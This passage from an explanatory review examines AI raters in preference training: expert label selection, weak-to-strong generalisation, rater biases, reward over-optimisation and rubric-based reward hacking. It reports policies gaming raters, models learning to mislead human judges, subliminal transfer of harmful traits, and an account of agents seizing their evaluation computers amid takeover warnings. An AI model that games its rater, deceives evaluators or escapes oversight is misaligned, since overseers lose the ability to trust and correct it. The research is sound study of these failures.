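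With an error limit of 5 per cent, the system cut the cost of labelling a set of maths problems by 78.5 per cent and mislabelled 4.0 per cent of them. On four other sets of questions, the savings ranged from 46 per cent for logic puzzles to 86 per cent for programming. These savings are hard to translate into money because Zeng and colleagues priced a human answer as if it were the longest answer the models could write, and did not count the labels used to set the thresholds.

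The questions also had known answers, and the guarantee assumes that the human is always right. More importantly, the guarantee limits only the average error rate. If 3 per cent of questions are about drug interactions, an AI that gets all of them wrong and makes no other mistakes is still within a 5 per cent limit. The guarantee also applies only to cases like those in the sample, and in reinforcement learning the policy's outputs keep changing, so they may stop resembling the sample.

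### Finding the people the AI predicts badly

An average can also hide mistakes about particular people. Ding and colleagues use three larger models to estimate where the small model that predicts people's preferences has gone wrong. If the small model gives answer A a probability p of being the preferred one, and the larger models give it q on average, the expected error is

s = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

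When the small model is completely unsure (p = 0.5), s is 0.25. When it is confident and the other models disagree (p = 0.95, q = 0.2), s is 0.72. The rule therefore ranks a case where the small model is suspected of a confident mistake well above one where it is unsure. If all the models are confident and wrong together, s is only about 0.05, and the case will probably never reach a person.

The method then multiplies s by two numbers. One is a fixed priority that the developer chooses for each person. The other is larger for people whose preferences the AI currently predicts badly. At the stronger setting in the paper, if the AI's predictions of one person's preferences score 0.75 out of 1 and its predictions of another's score 0.90, a label for the first person counts about twice as much as an equally informative label for the second.

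Ding and colleagues obtained human labels for 20 per cent of the comparisons. In one group of simulated people, choosing these comparisons at random raised the average quality of the training data from 81.9 to 85.5 out of 100. Choosing those on which the small model was uncertain raised it only slightly more, to 86.8. The new rule, with equal priority for everyone, raised it to 90.4.

Policies trained with the new rule recovered 75 to 86 per cent of the average improvement available from labelling everything, compared with 40 to 49 per cent for selection by uncertainty. For the worst-served tenth of people, the new rule recovered 72 to 105 per cent. The absolute differences are small, with an average advantage over the best rival method of 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 100.

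The choice of whom to favour had even less effect on the finished policy. Doubling the priority of a chosen tenth of the people, without the extra weight for those predicted badly, gave them more than a third of the labels and raised the quality of their training data by 9 to 10 points. But when Ding and colleagues trained policies with four different settings, no measure differed by more than 0.13 points for the people in the training data. Better labels may not be enough to improve how a model serves a neglected group, so developers who want that improvement should test the trained model for that group.

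### When does the choice of cases matter?

In a short-story experiment, Ye and Benton found no benefit from choosing cases over picking them at random. They tried three kinds of outputs to guide the AI rater's instructions, each drawn from a pool of about 100: random outputs, the outputs to which the rater gave the most variable scores, and the outputs on which the rater and the expert disagreed most. The last method requires the expert to judge the whole pool first. None of the three made the rater agree with the expert more than the others did. Two sets of instructions based on the same outputs differed more than the selection methods did on average.

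They tested this only on raters that learn from five to ten examples in a prompt, not on the fine-tuned raters that worked best. A handful of examples mainly has to convey the expert's general standard, and typical cases may do that as well as difficult ones. In the method of Xu and colleagues, a human label also replaces an AI label that is probably wrong, so finding the wrong labels helps directly.

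Other recent results conflict. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found random choice hard to beat when compared with selecting uncertain cases, using the same number of labels. Modern models may already have learned so much that most reasonable samples would improve them about equally. But *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed ways of choosing answers with as little as a sixth of the labels. Its new methods favour pairs in which one answer looks much better than the other, which is almost the opposite of selecting close calls. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also report needing fewer labels, and argue that the usual selection criteria come from other statistical problems and do not suit preference comparisons.

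The choice of examples can matter even when no simple rule identifies the good ones. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model score business proposals as each of nine human experts would. When they edited the model using a few of an expert's judgements, the result depended heavily on which judgements they used. A developer with a small sample could therefore get a good or bad rater by luck, so it may be worth building several and comparing them.

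Choosing which cases go to the experts helps most when the AI rater's mistakes are concentrated in a small share of cases and something other than an expert can locate them. In the example of 10,000 pairs, the tenth that the rater is least sure about contains 62 per cent of its mistakes. If the mistakes were spread evenly, no selection rule would find more of them than a random sample of the same size.

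Some whole categories of work are hard for an AI rater. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. The test has only 92 pairs, so the model's score could easily be off by ten points. But the pairs were probably easier than average, because researchers had discussed their disagreements on them and felt strongly about their verdicts. When a rater is this close to guessing, sending experts the whole category is safer than trusting the rater to pick out its own mistakes.

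### Why some checks should be random

Whatever rule a developer uses to choose cases, it distorts the AI rater's measured error rate. Experts who see only the 1,000 unsure cases will find an error rate of 30 per cent, when the rate across all 10,000 cases is 4.8 per cent. They will also miss the 180 mistakes among the confident cases. A random sample of 500 from all 10,000 would contain about 24 mistakes, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about two percentage points.

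A developer can have experts check a larger share of the unsure cases and still get an unbiased estimate of the total number of mistakes, as long as every case has a known chance of being checked. Suppose experts check half of the unsure cases and one in 50 of the confident ones, and find about 150 mistakes among the unsure cases and, on average, about 3.6 among the confident ones. Each mistake counts as 2 if it came from an unsure case and as 50 if it came from a confident one, so the estimate is 150 × 2 plus 3.6 × 50, or about 480 mistakes. Zeng and colleagues weight their sample in the same way. The method fails if the confident cases have no chance of being checked, because weighting can't account for mistakes that the experts could not have found.

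Random checks are also harder to evade. If experts see only the cases the AI rater is unsure about, an output that the rater confidently overrates earns a high reward and never reaches an expert. Training will make such outputs more common, even if the policy has no information about the checks. Under random checks, an expert might examine any output, including those the rater confidently overrates.

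The threat of a check is a weak deterrent if checks are rare. Suppose a policy gains some reward from exploiting the rater and loses some if an expert catches it. Exploiting the rater stops paying only when

chance of a check × penalty > gain

If experts check one output in 1,000, the penalty needed to deter a trick would have to be more than 1,000 times the gain from it, and such large, rare penalties would make training erratic. It is usually better to use what the experts find to correct the AI rater, so that the trick loses its reward on every output, not just the ones experts check.

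## Does the AI rater copy the experts' mistakes or add its own?

An AI rater that imitates experts can be wrong because the experts were wrong or because it imitated them inaccurately. More expert labels can correct inaccurate imitation, but they only reinforce mistakes the experts share.

### What an imitator does with an expert's mistake

Some expert mistakes are random slips. Suppose a panel of doctors judges 1,000 pairs of answers in which one answer recommends ibuprofen to someone on warfarin. The doctors pick the safer answer 900 times and click on the wrong one 100 times. Nothing in the pairs shows which ones the doctors will get wrong, so the best way to predict their choices is to pick the safer answer every time. A rater that learns to do this makes none of the doctors' 100 mistakes, though it agrees with them only 90 per cent of the time.

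Training a rater to agree with experts can make their predictable biases worse. Suppose the doctors compare pairs of answers about a small graze, and in 60 per cent of pairs they pick the answer that sends the person to a clinic, although on reflection they would call the visit unnecessary. A rater that always picks the referral agrees with them 60 per cent of the time, and one that never picks it agrees 40 per cent, so training for agreement rewards the bias. It also makes the bias worse, because the doctors got 40 per cent of these pairs right and the trained rater gets none right. A reward model would score the referral only about 0.4 points higher (the natural logarithm of 60/40), but it would do so in every pair.

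Experts can also lack knowledge that the AI has. Suppose a regulator has just published a warning about a drug, and the panel has not read it. The doctors approve answers that recommend the drug, while a language model with access to the warning could reject them. The rater should approve these answers if the developer wants to predict the verdicts the doctors gave, but reject them if the developer wants the verdicts the doctors would give after reading the warning. The two aims conflict only on this drug, where the labels favour approval. The developer can tell the rater to apply the doctors' standard to all the facts it has, but must then trust facts that the doctors have not checked.

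### Can a student do better than its teacher?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model copies the mistakes of a weaker one that supplies its labels. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know what might happen when people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to play the part of the people:

1. A small model, the weak supervisor, trains on correct answers to a task and then labels new examples, making some mistakes.
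2. A large model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, which shows the best result it could have reached.

The researchers measured the performance gap recovered, this time starting from the weak supervisor's score, so a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly recovers none of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from the labels of a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. The researchers then rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

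Students did much worse at reward modelling, usually recovering about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent on the preference comparisons OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size, which had helped with chess puzzles, made no difference. Burns and colleagues suspect that a student does well when it already represents the task clearly. A large model may represent whether a statement is true more clearly than which of two chatbot answers OpenAI's raters would prefer.

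The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. In reward modelling, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose, then began to fall before the end of the first pass through the training data. But larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

Further experiments changed the kind of error while keeping the labels equally accurate. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly, it was barely more accurate than the labels. In the most extreme test, the researchers included the weak model's answer in every question, and the average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. These results fit the doctors' example,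 in which a rater removes slips but keeps bias. The problem may be worse with real experts than with a small model, because language models are trained on a great deal of human writing and may therefore predict human mistakes more easily.

EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the basic experiment with an 8-billion-parameter student and a half-billion-parameter supervisor. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. Most attempts to strengthen the effect failed, including removing the labels that conflicted most with the student's internal signals.

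Later reward-modelling results are better than OpenAI's, at least for smaller gaps between the models. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the student beat its supervisor in nine of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On average, it scored 1.0 percentage point below a reward model trained on the original labels. The share of the gap recovered means little here because some supervisors already scored very close to that reward model. In one case the gap was less than a tenth of a point, so a student that gained 0.8 points recovered about 1,000 per cent of it.

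*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that the best weak supervisor for a student depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student picks up, so the most accurate supervisor can be the wrong choice. That would help explain why the many errors Tao and Li's small rater made on close pairs did so little harm. In *SwS* (2025), a weaker model's answers improved a stronger maths model after a filter removed problems on which the two consistently disagreed. The same filter would be risky with expert labels, because it could also remove the cases where the model could learn something from the experts.

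### Mistakes the experts did not make

An AI rater also has biases from its own training. For example, it may favour the answer it reads first. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped, and it gave the same verdict both times in only 65 per cent of cases. When they padded answers by repeating points in different words, two other models preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9 per cent of the time. Better models can therefore have fewer of these biases, and a developer can remove much of the effect of position by asking for each comparison in both orders.

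A rater's bias toward longer answers is harder to classify as copied or added, because people have it too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists a preference for longer answers and for fluent wrong ones among the common errors in human preference data. A developer can look for the source of the rater's bias by collecting pairs in which the worse answer is longer. If the experts choose the longer answer as often as the rater does, the rater may have copied the bias from them, but if they rarely choose it, the rater has added the bias.

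Models also tend to prefer their own answers, which Lambert calls self-preference bias. No human expert has this bias, and it matters most when the rater and the policy start from the same model, as they did in Ye and Benton's experiments. The rater could then score answers highly just because they are written in that model's usual style.

The rater makes some mistakes because it sees less than the expert did. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system being judged was given three passages and replied that they did not allow an estimate. An AI judge that saw only this careful-sounding reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

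Across a larger collection of claims, three AI judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source material and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. One judge cost at least ten times as much as another, yet the most capable judge without the source did worse than the weakest judge with it. If doctors consult a patient's record before they rate an answer, the AI rater needs the record too. A better model or more labels won't make up for leaving it out.

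Extra material can also mislead a judge. When Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on news summaries, giving it the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary by another writer erased 82 per cent of that gain. An article can have many good summaries, and the judge may have treated differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

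### How AI raters compare with expert panels

In earlier comparisons, agreement between AI raters and experts varied widely. OpenAI's grader for professional work came within five percentage points of the experts' agreement with each other, while Claude Fable 5 trailed researchers by about 17 points when judging AI safety proposals.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison, suggests the opposite. Forty-seven business professionals wrote 413 questions based on cases from their own work in Europe, such as a staffing decision that requires consulting a German works council. Six leading models answered each question. Two experts then ranked the answers, scored them on a general rubric and checked them against a list of requirements specific to the question. This took more than 4,000 hours of expert time. DeepSeek v4-Pro, which was not trained on these experts' judgements,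 filled in the same evaluation forms.

The table shows how closely the judges' rankings of the six answers to a question matched. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

| Basis for the order | Two experts | AI judge and one expert | AI judge and the experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Rubric scores | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
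| Checklists | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

If we ignore ties, the figures for direct ranking mean that two experts ordered a pair of answers the same way about 67 per cent of the time, and the AI judge and an expert did so about 74 per cent of the time.

Arnal and colleagues reject the conclusion that the AI judge represents the experts better than another expert would, pointing out that it exaggerated the differences between models. On a five-point rubric, the experts gave the best model an average of 4.14 and the worst 3.04, while the AI judge gave them 4.54 and 2.72. But the measure of agreement depends only on the order of the scores, so exaggerating the differences would not raise it. A simpler explanation for the AI judge's higher agreement is that individual experts' scores are noisier. The exaggeration would also do little harm in training, which compares outputs for the same prompt. On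 the checklists, the AI judge was stricter than the experts with every model.

A better reason for caution is that the six models differed a good deal in quality, and both the experts and the AI judge put them in the same overall order. A judge could therefore agree with the experts fairly often by recognising a strong model's style, without assessing whether the plan for the works council would succeed. That clue is much less useful during training, when all the answers come from one policy. The comparison also used only one AI judge and reported its scores only for the models' answers. Experts had written their own answers to 33 of the questions, and these beat every model's answer in 74 per cent of direct rankings. We don't know whether the AI judge would have preferred them too.

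An AI rater can also agree with experts on average and still miss serious faults. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives examples from code reviews. One program reserved memory without ever releasing it, so it would eventually crash under heavy use. An AI judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, while the human expert gave it 1. Another program contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave this program 4 and called its error handling "defensive".

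Wahi then rewrote the judge's instructions four times, with stricter definitions and limits on the score for known kinds of defect, but exact agreement with the reference scores fell from 46 to 43 per cent. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement to 52 per cent without any change to the rubric. There were only 54 code directories, so the judge matched the reference score on five more directories than before, and on three more than with the original instructions. Engineers had scored only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match them had scored the rest, so the percentages are weaker evidence of human judgement than the individual examples are.

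### Is human feedback really less biased?

According to Lambert's rule of thumb, human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI data has low noise and high bias. The difference matters because averaging removes only noise. If errors lean by a fixed amount and also vary at random, the typical error of an average of n judgements is

√(bias² + noise²/n)

Suppose experts' scores out of 100 all lean 3 points too high and vary at random by 20 points, while an AI rater's lean 8 points too high and vary by 5. A single expert score is typically off by 20 points and a single AI score by 9. Averaging 25 scores reduces the typical error to 5 points for the experts, but only to 8 for the AI rater.

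The evidence supports the half of the rule about noise, since trained professionals in EuroExec and HealthBench often disagreed about the same answer. The claim that human data has low bias is too generous in general. Crowdworkers rewarded links that did not work, and ChatGPT's users rewarded flattery. Human biases do less damage when they differ from person to person, because they then partly cancel out. A panel from one hospital or law firm may share the same biases, and an AI rater trained on its labels could end up with those biases in addition to its own.

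### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An AI can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the data it produces, which Cloud, Le and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the same base model (the model before any such instructions or further training) on the numbers alone. The new model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. Models also picked up harmful tendencies in this way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

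The effect mostly disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. Cloud and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. Suppose the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student's starting model. Then one small step of training the student to match the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from the teacher's altered behaviour and will generally move it closer.

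These experiments used text generated by the teacher. The 2025 paper did not test preference labels, so it does not establish subliminal learning from feedback. A choice between two answers contains at most one bit of information, and the policy usually wrote both answers. The policy is therefore not copying the teacher's outputs in the way the proof requires. A rater with a hidden preference could still tip thousands of close choices in the same direction. The effect found in the experiments applies more directly when a developer trains a rater on critiques written by another AI with the same base model, because critiques are generated text. Using critiques from human experts, or from an AI with a different base model, avoids most of that risk.

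### Work that no expert has judged

Developers will want to use an AI rater on cases unlike those the experts saw. Le and colleagues tested a mild version of this by training reward models on one set of preference comparisons and testing them on others about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. The average shortfall grew from 1.0 to 6.4 percentage points. Most of this came from the change of dataset, because the shortfall would have been about 5.2 points even if the reward models had learned from the original labels instead of a weak model's. A training method that kept the reward model's internal representations close to their original state reduced the shortfall only to 5.5 points.

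In some work, the experts' own judgement is unreliable. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that having AI agents do more and more of the research on making later AI systems safe could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. This research involves questions that have no clear criteria for an answer, such as whether good results on an honesty test mean that a model will be honest in real use, and people tend to get them wrong in consistent ways. A rater trained on their judgements would learn those errors, which are also the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

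The rater could also make errors that no person would make, or approve arguments that no person can follow. Adding more AI reviewers may not help, because they often share training data and parameters. If ten independent reviewers each miss a flaw 30 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. If they are copies that always fail together, the chance is still 30 per cent. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in this case the mistake would become apparent only after developers had released a dangerous system.

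The main reply, which is the idea behind weak-to-strong generalisation, is that a capable model may already have the relevant knowledge and need only enough feedback to show it what people are asking for. Moonshot AI had a similar hope when it trained its judge on checkable tasks and expected the skill to carry over. Bowkis and colleagues answer that models have become good at fuzzy tasks such as writing because people can judge writing fairly well, so this success is little evidence that models will become good at tasks people judge badly.

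Experiments by Burns and colleagues give each side some support. They trained models on correct answers to easy examples only and tested them on harder ones. Large models often did well on the language tasks. In chess, training on easy puzzles helped models solve somewhat harder ones, but it didn't help on the hardest puzzles and sometimes made results slightly worse. Even a flawless panel may therefore not be enough if it judges only easy cases.

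A developer can test this only where someone has a reliable answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists find easy to judge and other people find hard. For example, a developer could train a rater on general programmers' reviews of simple code changes, then have security specialists check its ratings of difficult ones. If the ratings were accurate, that would show that the rater can judge better in that field than the programmers it learned from, but not that it can judge better than the specialists.

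## What happens when a model is trained to please the AI rater?

Developers usually test an AI rater on outputs that the model already produces. Training then leads the model to produce more of the outputs that the rater scores highly, including those it overrates, so the rater becomes less accurate even though it has not changed. If training goes on long enough, the experts' score can fall while the rater's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

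### A rater that is right 95 per cent of the time

Suppose an AI rater scores 95 per cent of a policy's answers exactly as experts would, with those scores spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other 5 per cent contain an impressive-looking list of dead links. The rater gives each of them 10, while experts would give them 2. The developer has the policy write several answers to each question and keeps the one the rater scores highest, a method called best-of-n sampling.

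| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer has dead links | Rater's average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 19% | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 56% | 9.7 | 5.3 |
| 64 | 96% | 10.0 | 2.3 |

The experts' score peaks at 6.9, with five answers to choose from. With a rater that was right 99 per cent of the time, it would peak at 8.4, with 11 answers, but would still fall after that. The policy doesn't change in this example, so a test on randomly chosen answers would show the same 95 per cent accuracy throughout. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because the policy learns to add dead links to more of its answers.

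### The curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the experts. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those judgements. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

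They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model, which is zero when the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, and the starting model's expert reward counts as zero, the expert reward followed

d(a − b × d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method (this b is unrelated to a rater's reliability). Roughly, a is how fast the expert reward rises at first, and b is how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the reward there. The second curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance to its peak.

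The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That increase only raises d from 2.4 to 3.2, so the prediction did not go far beyond the original data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A curve shaped like the first formula fitted those methods about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

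Random errors alone would probably not produce the fall. If a rater's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point from the rater brings half a point of real improvement on average, so the expert reward never goes down. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

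More labels raised the expert reward and reduced over-optimisation, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't.

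Larger reward models also did better. As their size increased, b fell smoothly and, in reinforcement learning, a hardly changed. But larger reward models still needed about 2,000 comparisons before they improved much, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other internal results. A larger policy gained less from training because it was better to begin with, and its expert reward peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller policy's.

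These experiments measure only the gap between a reward model and the judge it imitates. If the experts reward the wrong thing, the policy can exploit that too, and the curves won't show it.

### Raters that write out their reasons

Leading developers have partly moved away from reward models that output only a number. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's training replaced them with a rater that follows a rubric, and the policy itself serves as this rater. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI uses an AI judge that writes a rubric and then ranks answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

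*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning before scoring makes a rater harder to exploit. An open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for the expert and scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller raters on these judgements. Some learned to give only the score, and others first learned to reproduce the expert's reasoning.

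Most policies trained with the score-only raters eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their rater, while the scores the expert gave them rose and then fell sharply. This happened with raters of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though it generally took longer with the larger ones. Giving a score-only rater a rubric written by the expert model for each request didn't prevent it.

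With the reasoning raters, the expert's scores kept rising. The raters' agreement with the expert on ordinary outputs would not have predicted this, because the 14-billion-parameter score-only rater reached 0.88 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning rater reached 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement.

But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found the policies had learned to fool the expert model too. One policy used the same trick in all of the more than 100 answers they checked. It avoided the user's request and presented the result in a way that AI judges rewarded. Adding a warning about the trick to the expert model's instructions didn't help. On a public creative writing test with a different AI judge, this small policy beat the comparison model about 90 per cent of the time and ranked above much stronger models.

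The experiment therefore shows that a high score from a stronger AI judge can be misleading, even if that judge wasn't used in training, but it doesn't show that reasoning prevents over-optimisation. The reasoning raters also needed the expert's written reasoning during training. When the researchers trained them only to reach the right score, the policies exploited them much as they had exploited the score-only raters. Ye and Benton's result with expert critiques is consistent with this.

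### Raters that follow a rubric

A rubric can fail because the rater applies it wrongly or because it leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, once with a weak rater and once with a strong one for each subject. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results. Before training, the weak rater agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while the strong rater agreed on 92 per cent in each subject.

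At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria the rater had just started giving credit for. They calculated the share of these that all three panel members said the answer did not meet.

| Rater | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

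By the end of training on the medical questions, about two-thirds of the apparent improvement in the policy trained with the weak rater was not real. That policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong rater was still improving.

The raters' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. If a criterion for the warfarin question requires an answer to warn about bleeding and suggest asking a pharmacist, a rater might give credit for the warning alone, for a warning that the answer only implies, or for a general remark about side effects. The strong rater made far fewer mistakes, but they were split among the three groups in similar proportions.

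Answers did not necessarily improve even when the rater marked them correctly. The panel compared the starting model with the medical policy trained with the strong rater. Panel members preferred the trained policy on 86 per cent of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.1 points higher than the starting model's for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

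About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. This doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline, and no human experts compared the answers. The rubrics also came from an automated collection, so experts might have written better ones. But 76 per cent of the weight in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics is also for things to include.

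Policies can even exploit a rater's preference for certain words. In one of Wahi's examples, an automatic optimiser raised a score from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by imitating wording that the AI judge favoured, though nobody had specified that wording. Real raters have several biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a rater to see when the policy began to exploit each one.

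### Human raters can be fooled too

Training against people's judgements can also teach a model to seem right instead of being right. Ye and Benton cite a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Human and AI raters are therefore both imperfect. AI raters may fall for tricks that a person would spot immediately, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but they may also find errors that a tired person would miss.

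### Remedies and what they cost

The table estimates how much extra expert work each remedy needs. It uses the earlier assumptions of five minutes for a score and 20 minutes for a critique, along with the sample sizes from Ye and Benton's experiments.

| Remedy | Extra expert labour |
|---|---|
| Fresh expert labels during training | About 500 hours for each round of 1,500 critiques |
| Early stopping | About 8 hours for each check of 100 outputs |
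| Several raters combined | None, if they learn from the same labels |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | None, apart from checks to set its strength |
| Larger rater | None |

Fresh labels cost the most, but they train the rater on outputs the policy has only just begun to produce. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a training run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add b × d × log k to the final expert reward. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from four to eight, which takes four extra rounds of labels instead of one. They derived this from their curve and did not test it, though later rounds did help in Ye and Benton's experiments.

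Early stopping takes much less expert time, but it only preserves the best result so far. Ye and Benton checked the policy every 50 steps in their experiments with rubrics, so 500 steps would take ten checks, or about 83 hours of expert time. They recommend catching over-optimisation early because they found it difficult to reverse.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no experts. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric asks for, and training should stop when the difference stops shrinking. In all four main runs, this happened within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak raters' own scores couldn't show when to stop, because they kept rising almost to the end. However, the panel scored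 answers with the same rubrics, so the warning sign probably can't reveal a fault that a rubric doesn't mention.

A developer could also combine several raters, for example by using the lowest of their scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combined reward models among the common remedies and credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Combining raters helps only if they make different mistakes, and they may not. Mahmoud's weak and strong raters made similar mistakes, and one policy fooled two different AI judges with the same trick.

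Training commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, it raised the policy's proxy reward but not its expert reward. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried a penalty with their score-only raters, and it didn't prevent over-optimisation.

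There is better evidence for using larger raters, because all three studies found that larger or stronger raters delayed or reduced the problem. Developers still use weaker ones partly because they cost less to run. Raters of any size also need some training or guidance in the task. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that AI raters without task-specific training were easy to exploit even in mathematics.

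With rubric raters, developers can also change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy has no fixed list to exploit. *RubricArmor* looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training. Neither would need much expert time. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, adding criteria for what an answer must avoid. Writing these could be a good use of a few expert hours.

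### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, said in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto (9 to 11 November 2026) that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures and summarises his argument. He argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He also argues that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, and that no proposed fix is yet reliable. In one example of such behaviour, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation.

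BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano had said before the lectures that RLHF was extremely hard to scale and "will probably break down at some point". The warning goes well beyond the experiments above, in which small models wrote bad answers to get high scores. A takeover would require far more capable models that pursued high scores, or something else, outside training while people tried to stop them.

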